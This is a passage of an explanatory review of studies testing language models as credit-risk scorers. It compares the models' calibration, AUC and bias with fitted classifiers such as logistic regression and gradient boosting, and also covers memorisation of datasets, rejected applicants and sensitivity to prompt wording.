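The researchers' main test used a US census survey. Each model read ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. As in lending, people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes, so a well-calibrated model should often be unsure. For the first method, the model chose between options A and B, and the researchers divided the probability it gave A by the total for A and B, then averaged the result over both orders of the options. For the second, they asked the model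 to state the probability as a number between 0 and 1.

| Model | ECE, from scores | ECE, stated | AUC, from scores | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The language models ranked people well. Most had a higher AUC than a logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million people, which scored 0.79, although XGBoost reached 0.90. But the probabilities from the language models' scores were poorly calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.14 for every language model, compared with 0.03 for the logistic regression.

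Instruction tuning usually made calibration worse, raising the ECE in six of the eight pairs of models. Base models gave most people a probability near 50%, while their instruction-tuned versions often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base version was underconfident by 7 points on average and the tuned one was overconfident by 22. When Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B fewer facts, both versions became less confident, as they should, but the tuned version's probabilities stayed much more extreme.

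This is a problem for lenders because the models they use are normally instruction-tuned. Such a model may push most of its probabilities towards 0 or 1, so an applicant with a 97% probability for "good" may carry much more than a 3% risk.

Asking for a number improved calibration for most of the tuned models but slightly lowered their AUC. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the AUC fell because models reused a few numbers, which gave many people the same score. The improvement also depended on the task. GPT-4o mini's stated probabilities had an ECE of only 0.05 for income, but 0.23 for employment. For predicting whether people had moved home, the ECE was 0.22 and the AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. None of the five tasks involved loans, so a lender would have to check a model's calibration on its own records.

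Calibration can also differ between groups. For the same actual chance of a high income, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people probabilities 17 points lower on average than Asian people, and the tuned Yi 34B gave probabilities 13 points lower. These were the two worst cases, and most of the other models had no gap this striking. If a lender applied one threshold to such scores, people with the same true risk would get different decisions.

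Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, extended this work to 31 datasets. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B no past cases and read probabilities from the models' scores. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama. On many datasets, the probabilities were too high or too low for almost everyone, even when the ranking was good, as one would expect if a model's scores reflected the relevant facts but assumed the wrong overall rate. Cruz and colleagues found a different pattern, in which tuned models were too confident in both directions.

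### Probabilities for the German loans

The 31 datasets included the German credit data, on which all four models did no better than chance. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.50, and the other three scored between 0.44 and 0.46. Their ECEs ranged from 0.21 to 0.47. Ren and colleagues used the 1994 version of the data, which has a faulty key, and this may explain why three of the models did slightly worse than chance.

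GPT-4o did better when its prompt included past cases. Lavecchia and colleagues compared it with ordinary statistical methods on their 300 test loans, using the other 700 to fit those methods and to supply past cases for the prompts. Their eight prompts covered every combination of format (list or prose), number of cases (50 or 250) and selection (random or most similar to the applicant). They calculated the applicant's risk as 1 minus GPT-4o's probability for "low".

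The table shows four of the eight prompts, and its last row is a calculated baseline. Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes raise it sharply.

| Method | Accuracy | Gini | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.7% | 0.596 | 0.490 | 0.163 |
| Average outcome of 50 similar cases | 76.3% | 0.593 | 0.510 | 0.168 |
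| GPT-4o, prose, 250 random cases | 72.3% | 0.488 | 0.702 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4o, list, 50 similar cases | 73.0% | 0.477 | 1.201 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o, prose, 250 similar cases | 72.3% | 0.385 | 0.811 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4o, prose, 50 random cases | 53.3% | 0.350 | 1.510 | 0.394 |
| 30% risk for everyone | 70.0% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.210 |

GPT-4o had some ability to rank these applicants. Its Gini coefficients ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, equivalent to AUCs of 0.67 to 0.74, and four of the eight prompts passed the usual minimum of 0.40 for a credit model. But all eight prompts produced less accurate probabilities than the constant 30% forecast, which uses only the overall rate, as measured by both Brier score and log loss.

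One-word answers would have hidden most of this. With 50 similar cases in list form, GPT-4o's accuracy was within one percentage point of logistic regression's, a difference of about two applicants in 300. But its log loss was more than twice as high, which means it was often very confident when it was wrong.

A simple average is even harder for GPT-4o to beat. The researchers used a standard search method to choose similar cases for the prompt, and also tested averaging those cases' outcomes. With both 50 and 250 cases, this average had a better Gini coefficient and Brier score than GPT-4o did after reading the selected cases. A test set of 300 is too small to rank the eight prompts against each other, but repeating the comparison on 100 random splits gave very similar results.

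Lavecchia and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o to state a probability. Doing so might have narrowed the gap, since Cruz and colleagues found that it usually improved calibration. The model also dates from August 2024.

### Stated probabilities from newer models

A predicted probability of default is hard to check against a real loan, because each loan has only one outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating companies. A simulated company defaults when its cash and access to refinancing, plus a random adjustment, fall short of what it owes. The models read a short memo that leaves out the random adjustment and the company's cash reserves. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could calculate the exact chance of default for each memo. One healthcare company, for example, had strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and a 12.3% chance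 of default.

They scored each model by how far its stated probability q was from the true probability p:

KL divergence = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The result is 0 when the two are equal and grows quickly when a model is overconfident. For the healthcare company, an answer of 30% would score 0.09 and an answer of 1% would score 0.20, although 1% is closer to the truth in percentage points.

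Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, each with 25 past cases in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true default probabilities. Eight of the 16 were "decision models", a new type that returns a probability directly instead of writing text. Across the benchmark's three subjects, most of the best options for a given price were decision models. In a separate comparison, the decision model Jev and the ordinary language model GPT-5.6 Luna both estimated default risk better with more past cases. However, the memos are much tidier than real applications and describe companies rather than people.

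Some current models still state very poorly calibrated probabilities on other subjects. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Flash rated the emotional intensity of texts, their stated confidence had ECEs of 0.53 and 0.64. A correction fitted to 1,000 labelled texts brought both below 0.03, and lenders can fit similar corrections to past loans.

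*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) found large differences between models that predicted whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores between 0.10 and 0.13, better than the 0.19 from predicting the average completion rate for every trial. Some of that success may not apply to lending, because a model may have read about a trial in its training text but is unlikely to have read a private borrower's repayment record. DeepSeek scored 0.22, worse than predicting the average rate. It answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and a lender would learn no more about an applicant's risk from such answers than from the word "good" or "bad".

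## Tests against recorded repayment

Since 2023, researchers have compared language models' answers with recorded repayment on several sets of loans besides the German one, using models from ChatGPT to Claude Sonnet 5. On these sets, no language model predicted repayment clearly better than the best classifier fitted to past loans. The gap depended largely on how many past loans the classifier learned from.

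### The 2023 benchmark and CALM

Three of the nine datasets in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues cover credit scoring: the German loans, the Australian applications and Lending Club. The other six cover fraud, company bankruptcy and insurance claims. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and seven smaller models answered each case with one word, such as "good" or "bad" for credit.

The researchers also built their own model, the Credit and Risk Assessment Large Language Model (CALM), by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 (training it further) on 45,000 examples of the task. The examples came from six of the nine datasets and included German loans outside the test set. The researchers held back the other three datasets, including Lending Club, to see whether the training carried over to unfamiliar data.

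The table shows accuracy on the three credit-scoring datasets. The last row is the majority baseline, inferred from the scores of models that seem to have given everyone the same label.

| Model | German | Australian | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | 80.4% | 90.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4 | 54.5% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 44.0% | 42.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 47.5% | 43.2% | 80.9% |
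| CALM | 56.5% | 51.8% | 57.1% |
| More common label for everyone | 66.0% | 56.8% | 80.8% |

On the German loans, ChatGPT did worse than a coin toss, and GPT-4 and CALM scored well below the majority baseline. The highest score for any language model was 66.0%, for the original Llama and the plain version of Llama 2, which both appear to have given everyone the same label. Every German score is a multiple of half a percentage point, which fits a test set of 200 loans, not the 300 the paper reports. On a set of 200, GPT-4 and CALM were only four loans apart, so the difference between them means little.

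A model can have some skill even when its accuracy is below the baseline, so the Matthews correlation is a better guide. *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024), a broader financial benchmark from an overlapping team, reported correlations on the German dataset of −0.10 for ChatGPT, −0.02 for GPT-4 and 0.00 for Gemini, none of which indicates useful skill. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 figures are unreliable, however, because each model has the same pair of scores on seven other datasets, from Lending Club to travel insurance, which is almost certainly a copying error. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these credit tests with the leading models of 2026.

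On the Australian data, GPT-4 beat the baseline by 18 points, although the applicant data consisted only of symbols and numbers. It may have compared each applicant with the one worked example in the prompt, or memorized something about this widely used dataset during training. The dataset's full name, Australian Credit Approval, suggests that its labels record the lender's decisions rather than repayment.

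CALM's training did not carry over to Lending Club. It gave no usable answer for 28.6% of the loans (its "Miss" rate), and its accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 80.9% for the model it was built from. That original model also showed little skill, since it scored almost exactly the same as the majority baseline. Fine-tuning helped more on one of the fraud datasets in CALM's training, where CALM reached a Matthews correlation of 0.19 and the original model was slightly below zero. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned a DeepSeek model for credit scoring in *Large Language Model-Guided Credit Scoring*. They claim the best results in most cases, but only among language-model methods of about CALM's size.

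### Did language models surpass conventional ones?

Feng and colleagues' credit scoring results do not support the claim in their abstract that language models can "not only match but surpass conventional models". The conventional models had the highest F1 on all three datasets. They scored 0.857 against 0.535 for the best language model on the German data, 0.875 against 0.746 on the Australian data, and 0.780 against 0.740 on Lending Club. Some language models had higher accuracy than the conventional model on Lending Club and on the more lopsided datasets, but mostly because they gave nearly everyone the more common label.

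The one clear lead over the conventional model is on credit card fraud, where GPT-4 has a Matthews correlation of 0.331 against 0.167. GPT-4's figure cannot come from the full test set. Fraud makes up 0.17% of the data, or about 6 of the 3,418 test transactions. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 81% and left 11% of cases unanswered. With those results, its correlation could be no more than about 0.14 even if it caught all six frauds.

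Feng and colleagues copied the scores for conventional models from other papers, which used their own test sets and in some cases rebalanced them. The gaps between those scores and the language models' scores are therefore approximate, whichever scored higher.

The F1 scores also contradict some of the accuracies. According to the paper, F1 treats the more common label as the target, but the printed values fit a different measure, the average of the two labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. If 34% of loans are bad and a model calls all of them "bad", its F1 for bad loans is 2 × 0.34 / 1.34 = 0.507 and its F1 for good loans is zero. The weighted average is 0.34 × 0.507 = 0.173, which matches the two plain Llama models' score on the German dataset. But the accuracy would then be 34%, and the table gives 66%, the accuracy from calling every loan "good". The same contradiction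 appears for these models on the other two credit datasets, so in each case the F1 score, the accuracy or both must be wrong.

The benchmark's bias tests found differences between groups, but their direction varied by model. Feng and colleagues compared how often each model approved good borrowers in different groups. On the German data, GPT-4's approval rate was 29 points higher for foreign workers than for others, while CALM's was 25 points lower. Because of the faulty key, however, the people described as foreign workers were not actually foreign workers. ChatGPT's rate was 14 points higher for older applicants than for younger ones, while GPT-4's was 10 points higher for younger applicants.

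### Claude Sonnet 5 and credit card clients

*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning switched off. It used a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, of whom 22.1% defaulted. The dataset's 23 features include credit limit, age, bills, payments and recent repayment status. The clients already had cards, so the task was closer to monitoring existing customers than to judging new applicants.

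The researchers fitted logistic regression, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and other classifiers to data on 24,000 clients. Claude's prompt included only 12 past clients, half of whom had defaulted. Claude gave a label and a probability of default for each of 2,000 test clients, and the researchers used the probabilities to calculate the AUC.

The last column below applies the five-to-one cost rule from the German data. These costs are approximate, calculated from the published recall, precision and F1. The last row comes from a test on 6,000 clients, with the results scaled down to 2,000.

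| Method | AUC | Recall for defaulters | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all 23 features | 0.719 | 47% | 53% | 1,350 |
| Claude, 8 features | 0.723 | 54% | 52% | 1,240 |
| Claude, 8 features and the forest's prediction | 0.782 | 49% | 56% | 1,290 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 25% | 71% | 1,710 |
| Random forest | 0.790 | 37% | 67% | 1,470 |
| Random forest, defaulters oversampled | – | 56% | 51% | 1,200 |

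With 12 examples, Claude ranked clients almost as well as a logistic regression fitted to 24,000, but clearly worse than the forest. It caught 47% of defaulters, compared with the forest's 37%, and its errors cost less under this cost rule.

Claude flagged about 20% of clients and the forest about 12%. Flagging more people almost always catches more defaulters, so Claude's higher recall is not evidence that it recognised them better. The balanced examples in the prompt may have contributed to the extra flagging, because they suggest a default rate of 50%. When Datta and Prahallad trained the forest on data with a higher share of defaulters than in reality, its recall rose to 56% and its cost fell below that of every version of Claude. A lender could get a similar effect from the original forest by refusing people at a lower predicted risk.

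### Combining Claude with a fitted classifier

Telling Claude to "act as a trained Random Forest" did not significantly change recall, F1 or AUC. Nor did giving it a list of the features that mattered most to the forest, or combining the instruction with the list. This is unsurprising, since neither the instruction nor the list gives Claude the rules the forest learned from 24,000 clients.

Keeping only the forest's eight most important features in the prompt raised recall by 7 points but barely changed the AUC. Using the forest to choose the 12 examples lowered recall compared with random examples, by 12.5 points when the examples were borderline cases and by 7 points when they were clear-cut.

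The largest gain came from adding the forest's predicted probability and label for each client to the eight-feature prompt. This raised Claude's AUC to 0.782, which was still significantly below the forest's 0.790, although Datta and Prahallad describe it as matching the forest. A lender that only wants to rank clients would therefore do slightly better using the forest's probability directly. The combination's recall was 12 points higher than the forest's, but a lower cut-off could raise the forest's recall too.

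The forest's predictions did not improve when the researchers added Claude's label and probability to its features, although the forest treated the probability as its most important input. Claude had read the same features as the forest and nothing else about the clients. Giving Claude the predictions of three classifiers instead of one did not help either.

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, dated June 2024 but posted two years later, Yang (2026) asked GPT-3.5 about 10,000 Lending Club loans. On its own, GPT-3.5 had an AUC between 0.505 and 0.553. When the prompt included a fitted model's predictions and instructions to reason as a group of experts, its AUC reached 0.627, still below XGBoost's 0.643. GPT-3.5 did add a little information about the return on each loan, where the best combination of the two forecasts gave its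 prediction a weight of about 5% and the fitted model's about 95%.

Datta and Prahallad tested one language model on one dataset. They drew one set of examples for each prompt, and their confidence intervals account only for chance in the selection of test clients. Different examples could have changed the results, as could letting Claude reason. Claude might also have added more if given information the forest lacked, such as a letter from the client.

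### Why extra columns may hurt

The gain from removing 15 features fits a broader finding by Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 classified rows of a table less accurately as the number of columns grew. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, they gave the model labelled rows and asked it to classify new ones, varying the number of columns by mixing the original columns into fewer or more new ones. The accuracy of eight ordinary statistical methods stayed level or improved as the number of columns grew. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better than the majority baseline on most datasets.

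The model could still read wide tables. When the researchers put the correct answers in one column, it copied them almost perfectly, even among 60 other columns. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference. The model therefore seems to have difficulty combining many columns into one prediction, as credit scoring requires.

These tables had numbered columns without names, so the model could not use what it knew about debt or employment. The problem may be smaller in credit prompts, which usually name their features. Garnelo and Czarnecki also ran almost all their tests on one model, without tools. A model that can write and run code could fit a logistic regression itself, but its answer would then come from that regression.

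### Larger sets of loans and fewer past cases

A language model is most likely to be useful when a lender has few past loans, for example with a new product. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JevRisk* with the decision model Jev. They used 307,511 applications to the consumer lender Home Credit and 546,018 three-year Lending Club loans.

In their system, ordinary code first does the arithmetic, checking each applicant's records for warning signs such as an instalment paid at least five days late. Jev then gives one probability that the person's occupation makes difficulty repaying likely and another that the applicant is a risk (for Lending Club, the second question is whether the applicant's recent search for credit makes difficulty likely). The system multiplies the two probabilities to get a score. One labourer received 0.36 and 0.52, for a score of 0.187, and later had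 payment difficulties. A state employee in the police sector with the same single warning sign scored 0.010 and had no payment difficulties.

The researchers also asked an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same questions and compared its first-token probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Each method ranked 4,000 test applicants per lender, half of whom were recorded as bad borrowers.

| Method | Past loans with known outcomes | Home Credit AUC | Lending Club AUC |
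|---|---|---|---|
| Number of warning signs | none | 0.587 | 0.574 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 0.617 | 0.605 |
| Jev | none | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 61,694 or 262,992 | 0.714 | 0.681 |

Without any past outcomes, Jev did about as well as a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 Home Credit loans or 3,000 Lending Club loans. It did better than one fitted to 300 loans from either lender. Logistic regression fitted to all the available past loans clearly did better than Jev for both lenders. A lender with few records would still need some past outcomes to check that Jev works on its own customers.

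None of these methods ranked applicants very well. Jev stayed below an AUC of 0.70, the usual minimum for a credit model. Yang and colleagues had removed the credit bureau scores that a lender would normally use, because these already summarise much of the risk. The figures therefore understate what a lender could achieve with a full application. Jev's AUC on the Home Credit data fell from 0.628 to 0.604 when it read the raw records instead of facts calculated by code.

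Fitted classifiers also did better in other tests that gave the language models no past cases. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri et al. (2025) found that the best of their small language models predicted loan repayment with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for a fitted classifier. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), which covers loans from three countries, reports that no language model beat logistic regression.

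### Fine-tuning on Chilean loans

Language models come closest to matching fitted classifiers when they also learn from many past loans. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, Beas Lagos and Díaz tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on consumer loans from Chilean banks. Some of their prompts told the model to act as a credit analyst, reason step by step or "take a breather". After fine-tuning, the best version of each model reached an AUC of nearly 0.80.

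This closely matched LightGBM, the best conventional model in the comparison. LightGBM uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), gradient boosting is often the strongest conventional method for credit risk, so LightGBM was a strong baseline.

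The result shows that a language model can learn to score loans about as well as a good classifier, but fine-tuning it requires the same kind of past records that the classifier needs. A lender that has those records can fit LightGBM on an ordinary computer in minutes. To be worth the extra trouble, the language model would have to offer something else, such as an explanation. Beas Lagos and Díaz had a credit risk expert rate one model's explanations without knowing where they came from. The average rating was 5.5 out of 7, although some explanations left out relevant facts or did not fully fit the data.

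Repeating the same queries at a temperature of 0 gave highly stable predictions. Higher temperatures made the predictions vary, especially when the model predicted default.

### Test data the model may have seen

Most of these tests use public datasets, and a language model's training data may include them, along with the outcomes. The model could then label the test loans correctly from memorized outcomes, which it could not do for a new applicant. A fitted classifier does not have this advantage if the researchers keep the test loans out of its training data.

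Garnelo and Czarnecki checked for memorised data by removing every row of one class from the examples and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to label those rows. A model that learns only from the examples should never give the missing label, because it doesn't appear in them. Claude gave it almost every time on well-known datasets about irises and breast tumours, and often on two others about wines and banknotes. The researchers concluded that Claude had memorised all four datasets, so they excluded them from their main analysis.

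Something other than memory may also explain the result. The prompt mentioned classes 0 and 1, so a model given only examples of class 0 could have assigned class 1 to new rows that differed from those examples. This would be easiest on datasets whose classes are far apart.

The check did not flag the Australian credit data, and the researchers did not run it on the German loans. Because the check used a different model and prompt from the 2023 benchmark, it cannot show whether memory helped GPT-4 on the Australian data.

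Memorising outcomes would inflate a language model's score, so it cannot explain why language models usually did worse than fitted classifiers. It is a greater concern where a language model did well. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved an AUC of 0.719 on card data that had already been used in published research by 2009, and Datta and Prahallad did not check for memorisation. Private records that could not have been in any model's training data would provide a more reliable test.

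### Old loans and new borrowers

A model that works on old loans may do worse on new ones, because lenders change whom they approve and borrowers' circumstances change with the economy. Researchers usually split their data at random, so the training and test loans come from the same period. Testing on a random split cannot show how quickly a model's predictions become outdated.

Yang and colleagues used the dates in Lending Club's records to fit classifiers to loans from 2013 and 2014 and test them on loans from 2015. For these classifiers, the test resembles real lending, where a model has to judge people who apply after its training data ends. The share of bad loans rose from 13.2% to 14.9% between the two periods.

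Lending Club's repayment records are a weaker test for a language model released in 2026, because its training text may describe how the economy developed after 2015, and perhaps how the borrowers fared. To test the model fairly, a lender would have to record its predictions for new applicants and wait for the outcomes. With three-year loans, the lender might have replaced the model before all the results were in.

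### Applicants whom the lender refused

If a lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid, and more repayment records of the same kind cannot fill this gap. Yang and colleagues note that their Lending Club data contains only approved loans, as the German data does.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600, of whom 60 default, and refuses the other 400. A new model would also approve 600 people: 500 of those the lender approved, including 40 who defaulted, and 100 of those the lender refused. On the recorded loans, the new model looks better, with a default rate of 8% instead of 10%. But nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have defaulted. If they all repaid, the model's true default rate would be 40 in 600, or 6.7%. If they all defaulted, it would be 140 in 600, or 23.3%.

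The missing outcomes for rejected applicants could favour either kind of model. A fitted classifier learns only from approved borrowers and may misjudge people unlike them. A language model's general knowledge might help it judge such people, or might mislead it. An AUC calculated on approved loans cannot show which model would judge them better, because the lender has already rejected many of the applicants it considered risky.

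The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and record whether they repay. It would lose money whenever one of them defaulted, and those borrowers would be left with a debt they could not pay.

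## Asking again and asking differently

A lender can find some of a model's errors without waiting to see who repays. It can send the model the same application several times, either unchanged or with only the wording or layout altered, and compare the answers. If the same applicant gets both "good" and "bad", at least one of the labels is wrong.

Repeating and rewording a prompt can show that a model gives different labels in identical runs, or that it gives the same label every time until the wording changes. Neither test can catch a model that gives the same wrong label in every run and under every wording, because the tester would have to know the right answer.

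### A borrower with a known answer

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, wrote a case with an answer that follows from rules in the prompt. A borrower has a gross income of €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments in the last 12 months. The prompt gives three rules:

- Low risk: debt payments below 30% of income and no missed payments.
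- Medium risk: debt payments between 30% and 50% of income, or one missed payment.
- High risk: debt payments above 50% of income, or two or more missed payments.

The borrower's debt payments are 40% of income, so the answer is "Medium". This tests whether a model can apply a rule, which is easier than predicting repayment.

The researchers asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a lightweight Google model, about the case using five versions of the question. They ran each version 100 times at each of three temperatures (0.8, 1.3 and 2.0), for 1,500 replies in all. Each run started with no memory of the others.

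| Prompt | Task | Required reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate the debt ratio and classify the borrower | category only |
| 2 | Classify the borrower | category, then an explanation |
| 3 | Classify the borrower and review the ratio | category only |
| 4 | Classify the borrower, calculate the ratio, classify the risk | category only |
| 5 | Give the ratio and the classification | ratio, then category |

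The answers depended strongly on the wording, although the facts and rules never changed. Every wrong answer called the borrower "High" risk. Asking the model to review or clarify its answer did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. One possible reason is that prompts 3 and 4 ask for a calculation but leave no room in the reply to write it down.

In some replies to the second prompt, the model corrected its first label. In one, it began with "High risk", calculated a ratio of 40%, went back and forth on how to apply the rules, and then wrote "Correction based on your exact classification rules" and ended with "Medium risk". Software that stores the first label it finds would record this borrower as high risk. So would software that stops the model after one label, because the model would never get to write the correction. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino took the whole reply into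 account, every answer to this prompt was right.

A model that makes no mistakes in 100 runs could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%.

To compare two wordings, the researchers use the total variation distance:

D(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that give answer i under one wording, and qᵢ is the share under the other. Suppose one wording produces 90% "Medium" and 10% "High", and another produces 60% and 40%. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so at least 30% of the answers would have to change to turn one set into the other. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two wordings have no answer in common.

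The next table applies the measure to three invented models that classify the same borrower.

| Behaviour | "High" under wording A | "High" under wording B | Distance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies between runs | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Depends on the wording | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always wrong | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The distance between a model's answers to different wordings detects only the model that depends on the wording. Because the right answer is known here, a tester can also measure each model's distance from a perfect one that always answers "Medium". That distance equals the error rate, which is 40% for the model that varies between runs and 100% for the one that is always wrong.

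Lowering the temperature can make a model both more consistent and less accurate. If the right answer is "Medium" but the model gives it a probability of 40% and "High" 60%, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces the right answer in 40% of runs. At a temperature of 0 the model answers "High" every time, and a majority vote over many sampled runs would usually produce "High" too.

The experiment covers one borrower and one lightweight model, at temperatures a lender might well avoid. It still shows that wording can change a label even when the task involves one division and three short rules.

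Where information appears can also affect a model's answers. In a second experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the same model "I am nigerian" in one message and asked it for the best music album in the next. Its answers varied over 300 runs. When they put both in one message, or moved the personal detail to an uploaded file, it named the same album every time. A lender that moves applicants' details from the prompt to an attachment should test the system again.

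### The same loans in different layouts

*Accept or Deny?* tested different layouts on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The ten models were Llama 3 and Gemma 2, each in two sizes with and without instruction tuning, and two versions of FinMA, a model fine-tuned for finance. The software compared the probabilities of the allowed labels instead of sampling a reply, so random sampling did not affect the results.

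The researchers wrote out each application in several layouts, including JSON, lists, plain text and the code for a web page. Two layouts came from earlier research. GReaT strings together short statements such as "age is 32, sex is female", while LIFT writes an ordinary sentence, such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months". They also tried three prompts for each dataset.

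| Data | Best results without worked examples | Effect of changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | GReaT with the tuned Gemma 2 9B, LIFT with the tuned Llama 3 70B | fairly small |
| Germany | lists and plain text with the FinMA models | much larger |
| United States | the tuned Gemma 2 27B, in every layout except LIFT | fairly small |

No layout was best everywhere, and natural sentences did not reliably help. LIFT also corrected spelling mistakes in the column names, so some of its effect may come from better wording.

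Contrary to the paper's conclusion that no language model beat logistic regression, language models did modestly better in a few cases without worked examples, all in layouts other than JSON. These cases are weak evidence of skill. With ten models, several layouts and test sets of at most about 290 loans, some combinations would probably come out ahead by chance. The logistic regression was also basic, with default settings and arbitrary numbers in place of categories. Many of the language models gave every applicant the same label.

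The data also have problems. The paper's summary lists 13 features for Ghana and 18 for the United States, but its detailed list for the American data has 13, so the summary may have swapped the two numbers. The American dataset's title, "Loan approval prediction dataset", suggests that its labels record lenders' decisions rather than whether borrowers repaid.

Adding worked examples to the prompts improved the F1 score by 4.9% to 59.6%. The prompts included two, four, six or eight examples, balanced between men and women. Gains were larger on the American data, while the German results stayed low.

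The examples had no consistent effect on fairness, which the researchers measured as the gap between men's and women's approval rates, both among all applicants and among those whose recorded label was favourable. With eight examples, the gap among favourably labelled applicants exceeded 10 percentage points for some layouts of the Ghanaian data. Without examples, the largest such gap for any language model in the JSON layout was 17 points, for the tuned Gemma 2 27B on the American data. One FinMA model had a gap of 16 points on the German data, and the researchers warn that models fine-tuned for finance could amplify gender bias.

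These gaps are poor evidence of bias, because a baseline that answered at random had gaps of 38 points on the German data and 35 on the American. Random answers don't favour any group, so either the test sets were too small or something went wrong in the calculation. The German data's code for sex is also unreliable. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair either, because a model that refuses everyone also has a gap of zero.

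### Past cases in the prompt

Worked examples can also bias a decision towards their own labels, as they did with GPT-3. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in newer models. The nine public policies in its main test cover matters such as refunds, warranties, travel insurance and tax penalties, but not loans, so the results are only indirect evidence about credit.

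The researchers chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed the model each request with three near-identical past cases, and changed either the recorded decisions or the facts in those cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered broken amenities but not minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved this request in three of six runs. When it also saw three weaker claims, it approved the request in none of six runs if those claims were labeled "deny" and in all six if they were labeled "approve".

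The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no labels, DeepSeek approved the request in all six runs when the past cases were the weaker claims. It never approved it when they were three stronger claims, such as a stay with no running water, which made ten minutes of hot water look like a minor inconvenience.

The table shows the average changes in the approval rate across the 65 requests, in percentage points. The label effect comes from changing the labels from "deny" to "approve". The facts effect comes from replacing unlabelled cases that deserve denial with unlabelled ones that deserve approval.

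| Model | Label effect | Facts effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

Opus, Terra and Sol showed no tendency to follow the labels, and with a second set of near-copies, Sol moved 7.9 points away from the labels. But the facts of past cases affected all three models. An average near zero can also hide changes that cancel out. With the second set, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

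Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced its label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, and telling it not to rely on them reduced the effect to 29.1. The similarity of the cases mattered more. When the near-copies belonged to a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 6.3 points and no longer statistically clear.

Correctly labeled past cases could also make the models' decisions worse. Yao and colleagues had three people judge some of the requests using only the written policy. Sol's decisions matched their consensus 94.9% of the time when it was given no past cases. When a keyword search supplied similar cases with correct labels, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's by 19.7.

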